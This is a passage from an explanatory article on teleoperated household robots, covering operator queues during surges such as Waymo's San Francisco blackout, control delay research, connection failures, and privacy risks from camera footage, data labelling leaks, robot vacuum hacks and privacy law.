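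The company can answer urgent requests sooner by moving them to the front of the queue. With 30 operators each taking 3 minutes per request, one becomes free every 6 seconds on average, even during the surge. A robot beside an overheating pan would wait about 6 seconds, while a robot with a capped bottle of bleach could wait 40 minutes without harm. This works only if few requests are urgent and the robots label them correctly. If a robot doesn't recognise the pan as dangerous, its request will go to the back of the queue.

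### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo had a surge like this on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and slow responses added to congestion.

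Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a more detailed timeline. Some lights went dark as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above the usual volume and responses slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections for confirmation. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total overstates how many cars were waiting for an operator. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, must be counting stops when it reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, because only 829 cars were in the area. It also reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least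 63 times, and that the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

The timeline fits the queue example, in which operators keep up until requests exceed their capacity and a backlog then builds within an hour. The numbers can't be compared directly because Waymo has not published its requests per hour or its response times for that evening. In February 2026, it had about 70 operators on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Seventy operators could handle 25,200 requests an hour if each answer took 10 seconds, but only 1,400 if they had to steer household robots for 3 minutes at a time.

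Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed an "operational management failure" rather than the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. A household robot company could make the same mistake by having its first hundred robots ask about every doubtful object, then keeping that rule when it has 50,000.

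Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and can mark a whole region as having a blackout so that cars there need to ask less often. A household robot company could similarly tell every robot on a street that the power is out and that a dark oven display is not a fault. A single message could not answer a thousand robots' questions about buckets, because each bucket may hold something different.

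A power cut could also switch off the home's internet router while the robot runs on its battery, so the robot's request would never reach the queue. Waymo's cars didn't have this problem.

### Feedback delay

Once an operator starts to steer, another delay matters. Feedback delay is the time between the operator's movement and the moment its effect appears on the operator's display. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, breaks it down as

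T_total = T_ctrl + T_proc + max(Tᵢ) + T_video

T_ctrl is the time the command takes to reach the robot, and T_proc is the delay from processing it. Tᵢ is the time body part i takes to respond. The parts respond at the same time, so the formula uses only the slowest part the task needs. T_video is the time the picture takes to come back.

In an invented example, a command takes 50 ms to arrive and 30 ms to process, the arm responds in 90 ms and the gripper in 140 ms, and the picture takes 120 ms. The total is 50 + 30 + 140 + 120 = 340 ms. A faster arm would not reduce the total, since the gripper is slower. A gripper that responded in 70 ms would cut the total to 290 ms, because the arm would then be the slower of the two.

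Software that runs quickly can still add a long delay. In Maniformer's tests, some of the filters that smooth the operator's movements took less than 0.01 ms to calculate but made the robot's motion lag by more than 200 ms. Adding up the software's running times would miss this lag, so a company should measure the whole delay from the operator's hand movement to the resulting picture.

The team also tested how delay affects precise work. Operators moved a simulated robot hand to match the position and angle of randomly placed targets of 2, 4 and 8 cm, while the researchers added delay to the controls. They ran ten trials for each combination of target size and delay. Delay had an especially strong effect on fine tasks, and the average time for the 2 cm target rose as the delay increased.

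| Added delay | Time to reach the 2 cm target |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | About 13 seconds |
| 200 ms | About 26 seconds |
| 800 ms | About 62 seconds |

Each extra 100 ms of delay added about 6 seconds. The operators overshot, waited for the picture to catch up and then corrected, and every correction brought another delay. Reducing the total delay below about 100 ms brought little further benefit.

Better controls can save as much time as a faster connection. In another of the team's tests, operators picked an item off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot. The median time was 35.7 seconds with hand controllers for every body part, and 16.7 seconds when software moved the waist and a headset steered the base and head. But people wore a virtual-reality headset for about 19 minutes on average before they felt discomfort, compared with 62 minutes at an ordinary screen. An operator on call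 for a whole shift will probably need a screen.

### Where the delay comes from

*TeleHairing* (Huang, Vilkki and colleagues, 2026) measured each step of the delay as operators guided a robot arm with hair clippers around a mannequin's head. The total time from detecting the operator's movement to the robot's next status report was 75.6 ms on a local network, 95.7 ms through a relay server within Finland, and 190.5 ms when the operator was in Hong Kong.

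Nearly all the extra time came from the network link. The step from the operator's computer to the relay took 14 ms within Finland and 117 ms from Hong Kong, while the robot's processing stayed at about 19 ms and its response at about 36 ms. For this robot, moving the operator closer would help more than installing a faster processor. The measurements exclude the returning video, so the full feedback delay was longer.

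A home's connection can also delay the picture more than the commands. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (Chen, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), the video needed about 30 megabits per second. When the researchers limited the link to that speed, the picture arrived after 87 ms and commands after 17 ms, and about 4% of the video data was lost. At 25 megabits per second, the video froze so badly that nobody could finish the task. A household robot shares its connection with everyone else at home. If its commands still arrive promptly while its pictures lag, an operator may steer by an old view without realizing it, so the screen should show how old the picture is.

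### Moving and waiting

Engineers studied delays in remote control long before home robots, because they expected people on Earth to control machines in space. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) tested how delay affects a simple manipulation task. They found that, under certain conditions, they could use measurements made without a delay to predict how long the task would take with one.

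The prediction works because operators cope with delay in a regular way. They make a short movement without feedback, stop until the picture shows the result, then make the next movement. This is the move-and-wait strategy. If a task takes T₀ seconds without delay and needs N waits, a delay of d seconds raises the total to roughly

T = T₀ + N × d

Suppose an operator needs 10 seconds of work to turn off a hob, and must also wait out the delay six times. The operator can still finish the job at each of these delays, but it takes about 12 seconds with a 0.3-second delay, 16 seconds with a 1-second delay, and 31 seconds with a 3.5-second delay.

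In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, a thesis supervised by Sheridan, Black (1970) confirmed this with an arm that could move and turn in every direction. To delay the camera's picture by 3.5 seconds, Black recorded it on one videotape recorder and ran the tape through a second, which played it back. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. They could do every task by moving and waiting, and the time they took grew in proportion to the number of waits. The delay most affected the final positioning, which required the most precision.

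Move-and-wait suits wooden blocks and a bottle standing on a worktop because they stay where they are during the wait. It fails with anything that keeps changing, such as a toddler, a flame or a spreading puddle.

An operator can avoid many of the waits by giving the robot a goal instead of steering every movement. "Put that bottle on the top shelf" takes one command, and the robot's own control system handles the rest without a delay. Waymo's operators similarly suggest a path and let the car do the driving, because remote driving is far more sensitive to delay. But a household robot often calls an operator because it can't do the movement on its own, and the operator then has to steer.

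### Delayed tasks that still succeed

Chen and colleagues offer evidence that delicate work can succeed despite delay. Three operators used a robot to push a thin wire through a model of the arteries in the neck, and reached the target in 53 of 54 attempts. A robot malfunction caused the one failure. Across the network conditions measured, the median one-way delay ranged from 8 to 392 ms for commands and from 13 to 523 ms for video. Attempts were slowest with the operator on site, but that condition always came first, so practice probably explains the later improvement.

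In a small side test, operators succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts with a one-way delay of 15 ms, and in the same number when the delay was raised to 300 ms with nothing else changed. When the researchers combined a long delay with lost data and a slow, uneven connection, successes fell to 25 of 32, and operators made more than three times as many errors per attempt as under the best connection. The main study used a different robot, and its eight clinicians and eight engineering students succeeded in 92.5% of 480 attempts.

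These results seem to contradict the 2 cm test, where 200 ms doubled the time. They differ partly because the main measure for the wire was whether it arrived within a time limit, while the 2 cm test measured speed. The tasks also differ. An operator can only slide or turn the wire, and the artery walls guide it and hold it in place during a pause, whereas a robot hand in open space can drift in any direction. Neither study tested this explanation, but it suggests that a drawer on rails should be easier to handle with a delay than a full glass.

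Success rates also don't measure how hard the work was. With 5% of the data lost, operators still reached the target in 28 of 32 attempts, but all eight clinicians judged the connection unacceptable for the task. Two participants used the sound of the robot's motors to judge when it had responded. A Tau operator can't do this because the robot's microphones are off.

The results were worse with ordinary users and an ordinary video call. In *From Canada to Japan* (Capy, Kwok and colleagues, 2025), 24 people in Canada used robot arms to move a bottle 40 cm while watching through Microsoft Teams. With an arm in the same room, 96% finished, compared with 75% using an arm in Japan with an average delay of about a second. The arms and bottles were different, so distance may explain only part of the gap. A resident who steers the family's robot from the office would be more like these participants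 than like a trained operator.

### When the connection drops

If the connection fails before an operator answers, the robot should take its fallback action. If it fails just after the operator sends an answer, the operator may believe the robot received it. The robot should confirm each answer, and the operator's screen should show if no confirmation arrives.

A connection failure is more dangerous during teleoperation, because the robot may be moving. At first, the robot can't distinguish a lost connection from a slow one, so it needs a limit on how long it waits before reacting. With a limit of half a second, an arm moving at 5 cm per second, the top speed in the haircutting study, travels 2.5 cm before it reacts. At 50 cm per second it travels 25 cm, enough to sweep a bottle off a worktop. An operator on a poor connection should have to work more slowly.

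Driverless cars stop somewhere safe when they lose their connection. Waymo's cars keep driving until they find a place to pull over, and Interiano describes a truck pulling off the freeway. Markey's office objects that this assumes the car can reach safety without the help it has just lost. The objection is stronger for a household robot, which may have called the operator because it couldn't put the cap back on a bottle of bleach. Before opening a bottle, an operator should check that the robot could set it down without help.

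Reconnecting needs care too, because the operator's hand may have moved during the interruption. In the haircutting study, a phone camera tracked a printed marker to control the arm. Huang and colleagues covered the marker during five trials, which caused 23 interruptions of 0.4 to 5.5 seconds. Each time the marker reappeared, the software took its new position as the starting point instead of moving the arm to make up for the missed motion. The arm's first commanded step averaged 0.64 mm. A household robot could use the same rule after a network failure, and the operator should look around the room again before moving anything.

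Some stops need a person on site. When the haircutting robot went into a protective stop, somebody had to clear it by hand from a control panel. In an empty house, a robot with that design would stay where it was until a resident came home.

### A spill, a hot pan and a falling glass

A robot that finds plain water spilled on kitchen tiles usually has time to wait for a remote answer. The main danger is that somebody slips, and the robot can stand beside the puddle and warn people while it waits. If the house is empty, even a 40-minute queue does little harm. If the water is running towards a socket, the robot has less time and should try to block the water or soak it up first.

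A pan of oil on a hot stove may or may not leave enough time. Suppose the oil will catch fire in 5 minutes, and that on a quiet day the robot waits 36 seconds for an operator, 10 seconds to connect, 30 seconds for the operator to understand the scene and 60 seconds for the operator to reach the hob and turn it off. The total is 2 minutes 16 seconds. If a resident must first approve the connection and takes 2 minutes, it rises to 4 minutes 16 seconds. During a surge the oil would catch fire long before anyone answered. (These times are invented too.)

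The robot should turn off the hob before it asks, since a mistake would only delay dinner. If it can't turn the knob, it should call the residents and the operator at once, and the company should let an operator connect in an emergency without separate approval. A faster connection would save only a few seconds, whereas having an operator available could save many minutes. If the oil is already burning, the robot should raise the alarm without waiting for advice.

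A remote operator cannot respond in time to help a robot catch a falling glass. From a worktop 90 cm high, the glass reaches the floor in 0.43 seconds. At Waymo's American transmission speed, sending the picture out and the command back takes 0.3 seconds. That leaves 0.13 seconds, which is shorter than a person's reaction time, and the robot's arm would still have to move. The robot has to decide by itself whether to reach for the glass or let it fall. An operator could help earlier, by noticing that the glass is too close to the edge, or afterwards, by finding the broken pieces before someone walks in barefoot.

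## Privacy when a remote operator looks into the home

An operator can only help with what they can see, and a picture clear enough to show the label on a bottle of descaler will also show a bank statement next to it. Someone who steers a robot through a home may see medicines, unmade beds and children getting out of the bath. The household can hide some of this, but doing so may also hide what the operator needs to see.

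### Where the pictures go

The robot captures pictures and sound, the operator sees or hears some of them live, and the company may store them and then train its AI on them. A protection at one stage may not apply at the next. For example, Suprema's *Configure Privacy & Overlay Settings*, a guide to security cameras, explains that face blurring changes only the displayed video, while the AI analyzes the original. Buyers of a robot that blurs people may want to ask whether the company also blurs the recordings it keeps.

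NEO's two cameras have wide-angle fisheye lenses, so a picture of the bucket will probably include much of the kitchen. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that 1X's operators can see and, unlike Tau's, also hear through the robot. NEO also has a 5G connection, according to 1X, so switching off the home's router may not disconnect it.

Recordings of operators at work are valuable for training. On an older page, 1X says that before teaching its robots a new task, it checks that a person in a VR headset can do it while seeing through the robot's cameras. If the person can, a neural network that receives the same pictures should in principle be able to learn the task. "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product," said Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive.

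An owner who doesn't want to contribute training data should refuse before the first session, because deleting a video of the kitchen later doesn't remove what the model learned from it. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer interviewed for TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), warned that training on sensitive data is "virtually impossible to completely unwind".

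### What 1X has promised

1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which buyers consent to when they pre-order, doesn't mention the robot's cameras, microphones or operators. It deals with the company's website, including contact details, payments and cookies. The privacy policy of Figure, a rival of 1X, does cover photos, videos and recordings of users and their surroundings, according to ConductAtlas' *Sensory Data Collection*.

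1X's promises about the robot appear mostly in its FAQ and press reports. According to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions*, operators need the owner's approval, see people only as blurred shapes, and must respect no-go zones that the owner sets in the app. The blog Boxmining adds that the operators are vetted employees in the United States, but it says that people "can" be blurred, which may mean the owner has to turn blurring on.

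Captain Compliance, a company that checks websites for legal problems, describes a light on NEO's ear that glows when someone is watching. 1X's order page also mentions ear lights, but says they show the robot's "battery, attention, etc." and doesn't list an operator's presence.

Accounts also differ on whether owners can refuse to share data. 1X's FAQ, as quoted by TechRadar, says that anyone who doesn't want to help improve NEO "can always opt out", and that 1X neither sells the data nor uses it to build a profile of the owner. Boxmining interprets this as a complete opt-out, while BGR reports that it covers only "certain" collection and sharing. But The Jerusalem Post, citing a Wall Street Journal interview with Børnich, reports that 1X will ask everyone who pre-orders to let operators look into their home so it can collect training data. Particle.news describes data collection as a condition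 for early buyers.

The reports may treat two permissions as one. An owner may have to let an expert watch for the laundry to get done, but still be able to keep the recording out of training. That doesn't fit The Jerusalem Post's account, which gives training as the reason for the access. 1X's pre-order terms don't require buyers to share data, so a buyer should check the Terms of Sale for such a requirement before paying the balance.

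Few respondents to a TechRadar poll were comfortable with a robot that learns from data in their home. Of the 870 WhatsApp followers who replied, 340 chose "Sounds awful and a total breach of privacy", 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, and 48 were happy to let it train in their home. People who follow a technology site and choose to answer a poll aren't typical of the public.

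### What each protection can hide

An operator who sees a blurred shape on the kitchen floor may recognise a person lying down, but not see that the person is bleeding or has blue lips. Blurring can also make it hard to tell a child from an adult, which matters if the person nods when the operator asks for permission to pour bleach. Software could instead draw a stick figure over each person, which would show how they are lying or moving without showing their face or body. Both methods require the software to detect the person first, so if it misses someone half under a blanket, the operator will see them unobscured.

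No-go zones can contain the problem that the robot needs help with. In *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots*, Butler, Huang and colleagues (2015) surveyed 50 people about a robot with a remote operator. Respondents were significantly more concerned about privacy in bedrooms and bathrooms than in kitchens and living rooms. Many owners will therefore want to close the bathroom to operators, although it has taps and drains that can leak. If water runs out from under the door, the operator can mop the hall but can't turn off the tap. In such a case, the owner could let the robot enter by itself, without sending pictures, to close a valve it already knows how to close.

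Owner approval fails when the owner can't be reached, which is often why the robot needs an operator. If the owner approves 40% of requests within two minutes, the availability of the remote operator in the earlier examples falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. That figure is too high if the robot has already tried the owner, because someone who missed a question about the bucket will probably miss the approval request too.

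An ear light alerts people that a remote operator is watching only if they can see it and know what it means, and it doesn't block any of the operator's view. Someone standing behind the robot can't see the light, and a visitor may mistake it for a low-battery warning. A spoken announcement such as "A person from 1X is now watching through my cameras" would be clearer.

### Tidying a table through a filter

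Butler and colleagues also tested how well operators work when they see less. They first showed 47 people pictures or short videos of nine household objects, such as a credit card, a pregnancy test and a pair of trousers, each seen through four filters. People were most comfortable with filters based on superpixels. These filters group neighbouring pixels of similar colour and replace each group with its average colour, which removes text but keeps the outlines of objects. A second version also shifts every colour to its opposite on the colour wheel, to disguise familiar brands.

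Eighteen people then steered a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms, from behind a barrier. They had four minutes to put three objects from a table into a box. Each person did this with three different views and a different set of objects each time:

- a clear view, with the unfiltered camera picture and a 3D image;
- an obscured view, with superpixels in shifted colours and a 3D image of only the objects on the table, without colour;
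- a box view, in which a plain box replaced each object.

After each round, the operators took a quiz about what had been on the table, including whether there was any medication or political literature. They then used the robot again, this time only to find out as much as they could.

People put about as many objects in the box with the obscured view as with the clear view. They rated the obscured view 0.67 points harder to use on a five-point scale but 2.06 points better for privacy. When they tried to snoop, they scored significantly lower on the quiz with the obscured view. Some pushed objects around to expose the labels or held them closer to the camera, which doubled their quiz scores with the clear view but didn't significantly raise them with either filter. People also improved with practice, especially with the box view, so a filter that slows operators at first may not slow them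 for long.

These results are encouraging for tidying, but they don't carry over to hazards. In the quiz, an operator who didn't recognise the medication on the table counted as a success for privacy, but the same failure is dangerous if the robot finds a pill on the carpet of a house with a toddler.

The filter would be just as unhelpful with the bucket. It removes text, so the operator couldn't read the label on the empty bottle. It would also turn the purple bottle green, so an adult's reply that "the purple one is descaler" would confuse the operator. Maya Cakmak, one of the researchers, described the effect in Newscana's *Cleaning bot operators get censored view of your home* (2014): "Your house doesn't seem like your house anymore, it seems like any house." The operator therefore couldn't tell what was out of place.

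In the earlier bucket example, an operator's answer saved 2.8 when the operator saw a close-up of the label and 0.4 otherwise, before subtracting anything for the request itself. A filter that hides the label would therefore remove about six-sevenths of the answer's benefit.

Butler and colleagues tested only one task, and with 18 people and three objects a small loss of performance would have been hard to detect. They also didn't measure how often operators knocked things over. *Privacy Sensitive Robotics* (2018) lists two other groups that studied the same trade-off. One of them, Klow, Proby and colleagues, also considered the operator's mental workload in *Privacy, Utility, and Cognitive Load in Remote Presence Systems* (2017). Workload matters because an operator straining to make out a bottle may pay less attention to a child nearby.

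In the second survey, 59% of respondents would show operators clearer pictures in some cases, for instance if certain objects stayed hidden or the operator asked first. Only 19% agreed without conditions, and 16% refused outright. A household robot therefore needs to be able to change what it filters to suit the situation.

### Showing the operator less

Homeowners can hide parts of the home from a remote operator without blurring the whole picture. Newscana reports that Bill Smart of Oregon State University built a system for remote operators to change bed sheets with a PR2 robot, in which homeowners mark the three-dimensional areas they want hidden. An owner could mark the desk where the post piles up and leave the kitchen floor clear.

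The robot can also send less in the first place.

| What the operator receives | What it can settle | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A text description | Whether a product the robot has named is safe to mix with bleach | Anything the robot didn't notice |
| A cropped picture of the label | What the product is | A second bottle behind the bin |
| One picture of the whole kitchen | Whether there are other containers in view | Anything behind an object, and anything that has moved since |
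| Live video from a camera the operator can move | Where the liquid probably came from | Smells, and whatever the cameras can't reach |

A picture that reveals less about the family can be more useful to the operator. The operator can learn more about the liquid from a close-up of the bottle's label than from live video of clear liquid in a bucket, and the close-up shows almost nothing about the family. So if the robot has found the bottle, it should start with the close-up.

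A text description of the scene is the most private option but also the riskiest, because it can include only what the robot noticed, and robots may miss many hazards. Cropping an image has the same weakness, because the robot decides what to cut. An operator who gets only part of the scene must be able to answer "I can't tell from this" and ask to see more. The operator should say what they are looking for, so that a resident can approve "a picture of the floor around the bin" rather than a view of the whole house.

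For emergencies, the owner can decide beforehand when an operator may see everything. Amazon's wheeled home robot, Astro, has a related design. It processes the sensor data it needs for navigation on the robot itself instead of sending it to the cloud. With a subscription, owners can also have it stream video to cloud storage when events they choose occur, such as the robot detecting someone it doesn't recognise. A humanoid could likewise keep its pictures at home until a smoke alarm sounds or a person on the floor doesn't respond, and then connect an operator without further approval.

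False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose, using invented rates, that someone in the house collapses once in five years and the robot wrongly detects a collapse once a month, perhaps because somebody is doing yoga. In those five years, it would open the cameras 61 times, and 60 of those times the operator would be looking at a healthy person who hadn't agreed to it. The robot can prevent most of these intrusions by saying, "I think you may be hurt. I will call an operator in 20 seconds unless you tell me not to." Someone doing yoga will stop the call, but it will still go through if the person is unconscious. Afterwards, the household should get a copy of everything the operator saw.

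Owners will find it hard to set such rules in the abstract. Butler and colleagues found that people were significantly more concerned about a credit card, trousers and a messy room when they saw pictures of them than when they read the words for them. They recommend showing people images of their own home when asking for their preferences. During set-up, the robot could take a picture in each room and ask, "May an operator see this if there is a leak?"

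### The Roomba pictures

The best-known leak from a home robot came through workers hired to label its pictures, not through a break-in. In 2020, iRobot was collecting pictures from test versions of its Roomba vacuum, and Scale AI, a company that labels data for AI training, had workers in Venezuela mark the objects in them. According to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), the workers shared at least 15 of the pictures in social media groups where they talked about their jobs. One showed a woman on the toilet and another showed a child. HotHardware reports that Scale AI had received more than two million images from iRobot.

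iRobot replied that the pictures came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements, not from customers. Testers showed the magazine their agreements. These mentioned machine learning and promised to vet outside companies, but never explained that people would look at the pictures. One tester, who received a $30 gift card for three months of data, had assumed that any viewing for labelling would stay within a company. iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI after the magazine asked about the images.

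iRobot had a good reputation for privacy before this. Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas* notes that the company had been on its "Best Of" list year after year, and that a security firm iRobot hired in 2022 found no problems with one Roomba model. But testing a robot for weaknesses doesn't show what people will do with its pictures once they have left the home. 1X says it vets its operators, and buyers should ask whether anyone who labels the recordings later is vetted too.

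### Break-ins to robot vacuums

Outsiders have also gained access to household robots directly. In 2024, Daniel Swenson of Minnesota heard what sounded like a voice coming from his Ecovacs robot vacuum. The app showed that a stranger was using its live camera and remote control, according to Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024). Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* reports that another Ecovacs vacuum chased a dog around a Los Angeles home the same day, and that the number of hacked vacuums is unclear.

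In February 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal gained access to nearly 7,000 robot vacuums in 24 countries while trying to drive his new DJI Romo with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the Romo communicates with DJI's servers, according to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He then extracted the digital token that proved he owned his vacuum, and the servers accepted it for the others too, giving him access to their live cameras, microphones and floor plans. Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of exploiting it, and DJI sent out automatic patches, according to *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (Tatar, 2026).

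A similar flaw in Shark vacuums became public in July. A security researcher copied a certificate, a kind of digital identity card, from one vacuum and found that it could give full control of others. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that about 674,000 devices responded to a test signal within a day. The researcher didn't break into each of them, and Vacuum Wars found no public evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. According to Tom's Hardware, the researcher first reported the flaw on March 1. The maker, SharkNinja, patched it on July 20, twenty weeks later.

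DJI's and SharkNinja's servers had the same kind of flaw. They checked that a request came from a genuine device or owner, but not whether the sender had any right to the particular vacuum, so valid credentials for one vacuum also worked on others.

A company with remote operators needs remote access to every robot it has sold, so a mistake of this kind could be worse. An attacker could also use a humanoid's hands, for example to open a drawer that a vacuum could only film from the outside. Owner approval and no-go zones help only if the robot enforces them itself, because an attacker who controls the company's servers could change settings stored there. The light that shows someone is watching should be wired to the video connection so that no software can turn it off.

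Some robots stay connected to remote servers without their users knowing. Sabouri (2026) notes in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* that robots from the Chinese company Unitree maintained a continuous connection to the company's servers, and that this connection could have served as a back door. The survey covers four-legged robots used mostly in industry and by armed forces, but a buyer of any home robot could ask whether it stays connected when no operator is helping.

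### People who never agreed

The owner who accepts the terms is rarely the only person on camera. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project told MIT Technology Review that iRobot's agreement left one person to "unilaterally affirm the consent of every person within the home". In the agreement, iRobot encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive from the robot's path, including children, which is hardly possible when the robot moves around a family home.

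Parents can consent for a small child, but they should still keep operators out of the room at bath time. A teenager is old enough to have a say and should be able to close their own bedroom to operators without asking a parent to change the settings. The same goes for an adult who shares the home but didn't buy the robot.

Visitors usually learn about the cameras only when they see the robot. One of iRobot's testers mentioned a prominent sticker on the vacuum that warned of video recording. A sticker tells visitors about the recording without giving them a choice, and a plumber who has already started work on the sink can't easily leave. The owner can tell guests before they come, and the robot can offer to face the wall or go to its charger while they are there. If it needs an operator during the visit, it should say so aloud and give the guest time to leave the room.

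Nannies, carers and cleaners are in a weaker position because they may lose the job if they refuse to be filmed. They may spend more hours with the robot than its owner does, and the owner can watch them through the app. Before they start, their employer should tell them which rooms the robot films, who can watch and how long the company keeps the recordings. They should also have somewhere to eat or make a phone call off camera. Butler and colleagues did not study people who happen to be near the robot, and warn that knowing the video is filtered may not be enough to make them comfortable.

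### The law in the United States and Europe

The United States has no general federal privacy law for such recordings, so protection depends largely on the state. TechRadar counted 20 states with data privacy laws in April 2025. Some states also have narrower laws that affect robots. Sony could not sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois because the dog's face recognition conflicted with the state's law on biometric data. A household robot that recognises residents by face or voice, for example to tell children from adults, could have the same problem. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it, which could affect robots with live microphones.

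In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects anyone who can be identified from a recording, including guests and employees who never signed an agreement. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, for each use of the recording. Live help and AI training are different uses, so consent to one doesn't cover the other. iRobot's test agreement named the company as the "controller" of testers' data, the GDPR's term for whoever decides how and why to use it. Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that such a company can't pass all its responsibility for privacy on to the person who takes the robot home.

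Recordings can also reach the police or a court. McGee warns that data a user believes is private may be subject to a subpoena or a search warrant. The surest protection is for the company to delete recordings soon after the job, because it cannot hand over footage it no longer has. But early deletion would destroy the evidence of who told the robot to pour the bleach. A company could keep the operator's commands and a few cropped pictures for longer and delete the rest.

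### How an operator differs from a cleaner

A family that employs a cleaner already lets a stranger see its bedrooms, post and medicines, with nothing blurred and no log of where the cleaner looked. By that comparison, a vetted operator whose every movement is recorded is no worse, and may be better. The comparison is fair for much of what an operator sees during a booked hour of laundry.

A remote operator raises privacy concerns that a visiting cleaner does not. A robot can record a room in enough detail for someone to examine it years later, whereas a cleaner can only remember it. The family also knows the cleaner's face and can see which room they are in. Butler and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about a remote operator because distance makes the operator anonymous. The robot's cameras also stay in the house overnight, after a cleaner would have gone home.

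An even larger difference is the number of homes exposed. A thief who steals a cleaner's keys can enter the few homes on that cleaner's round, while Azdoufal's single token gave access to nearly 7,000.
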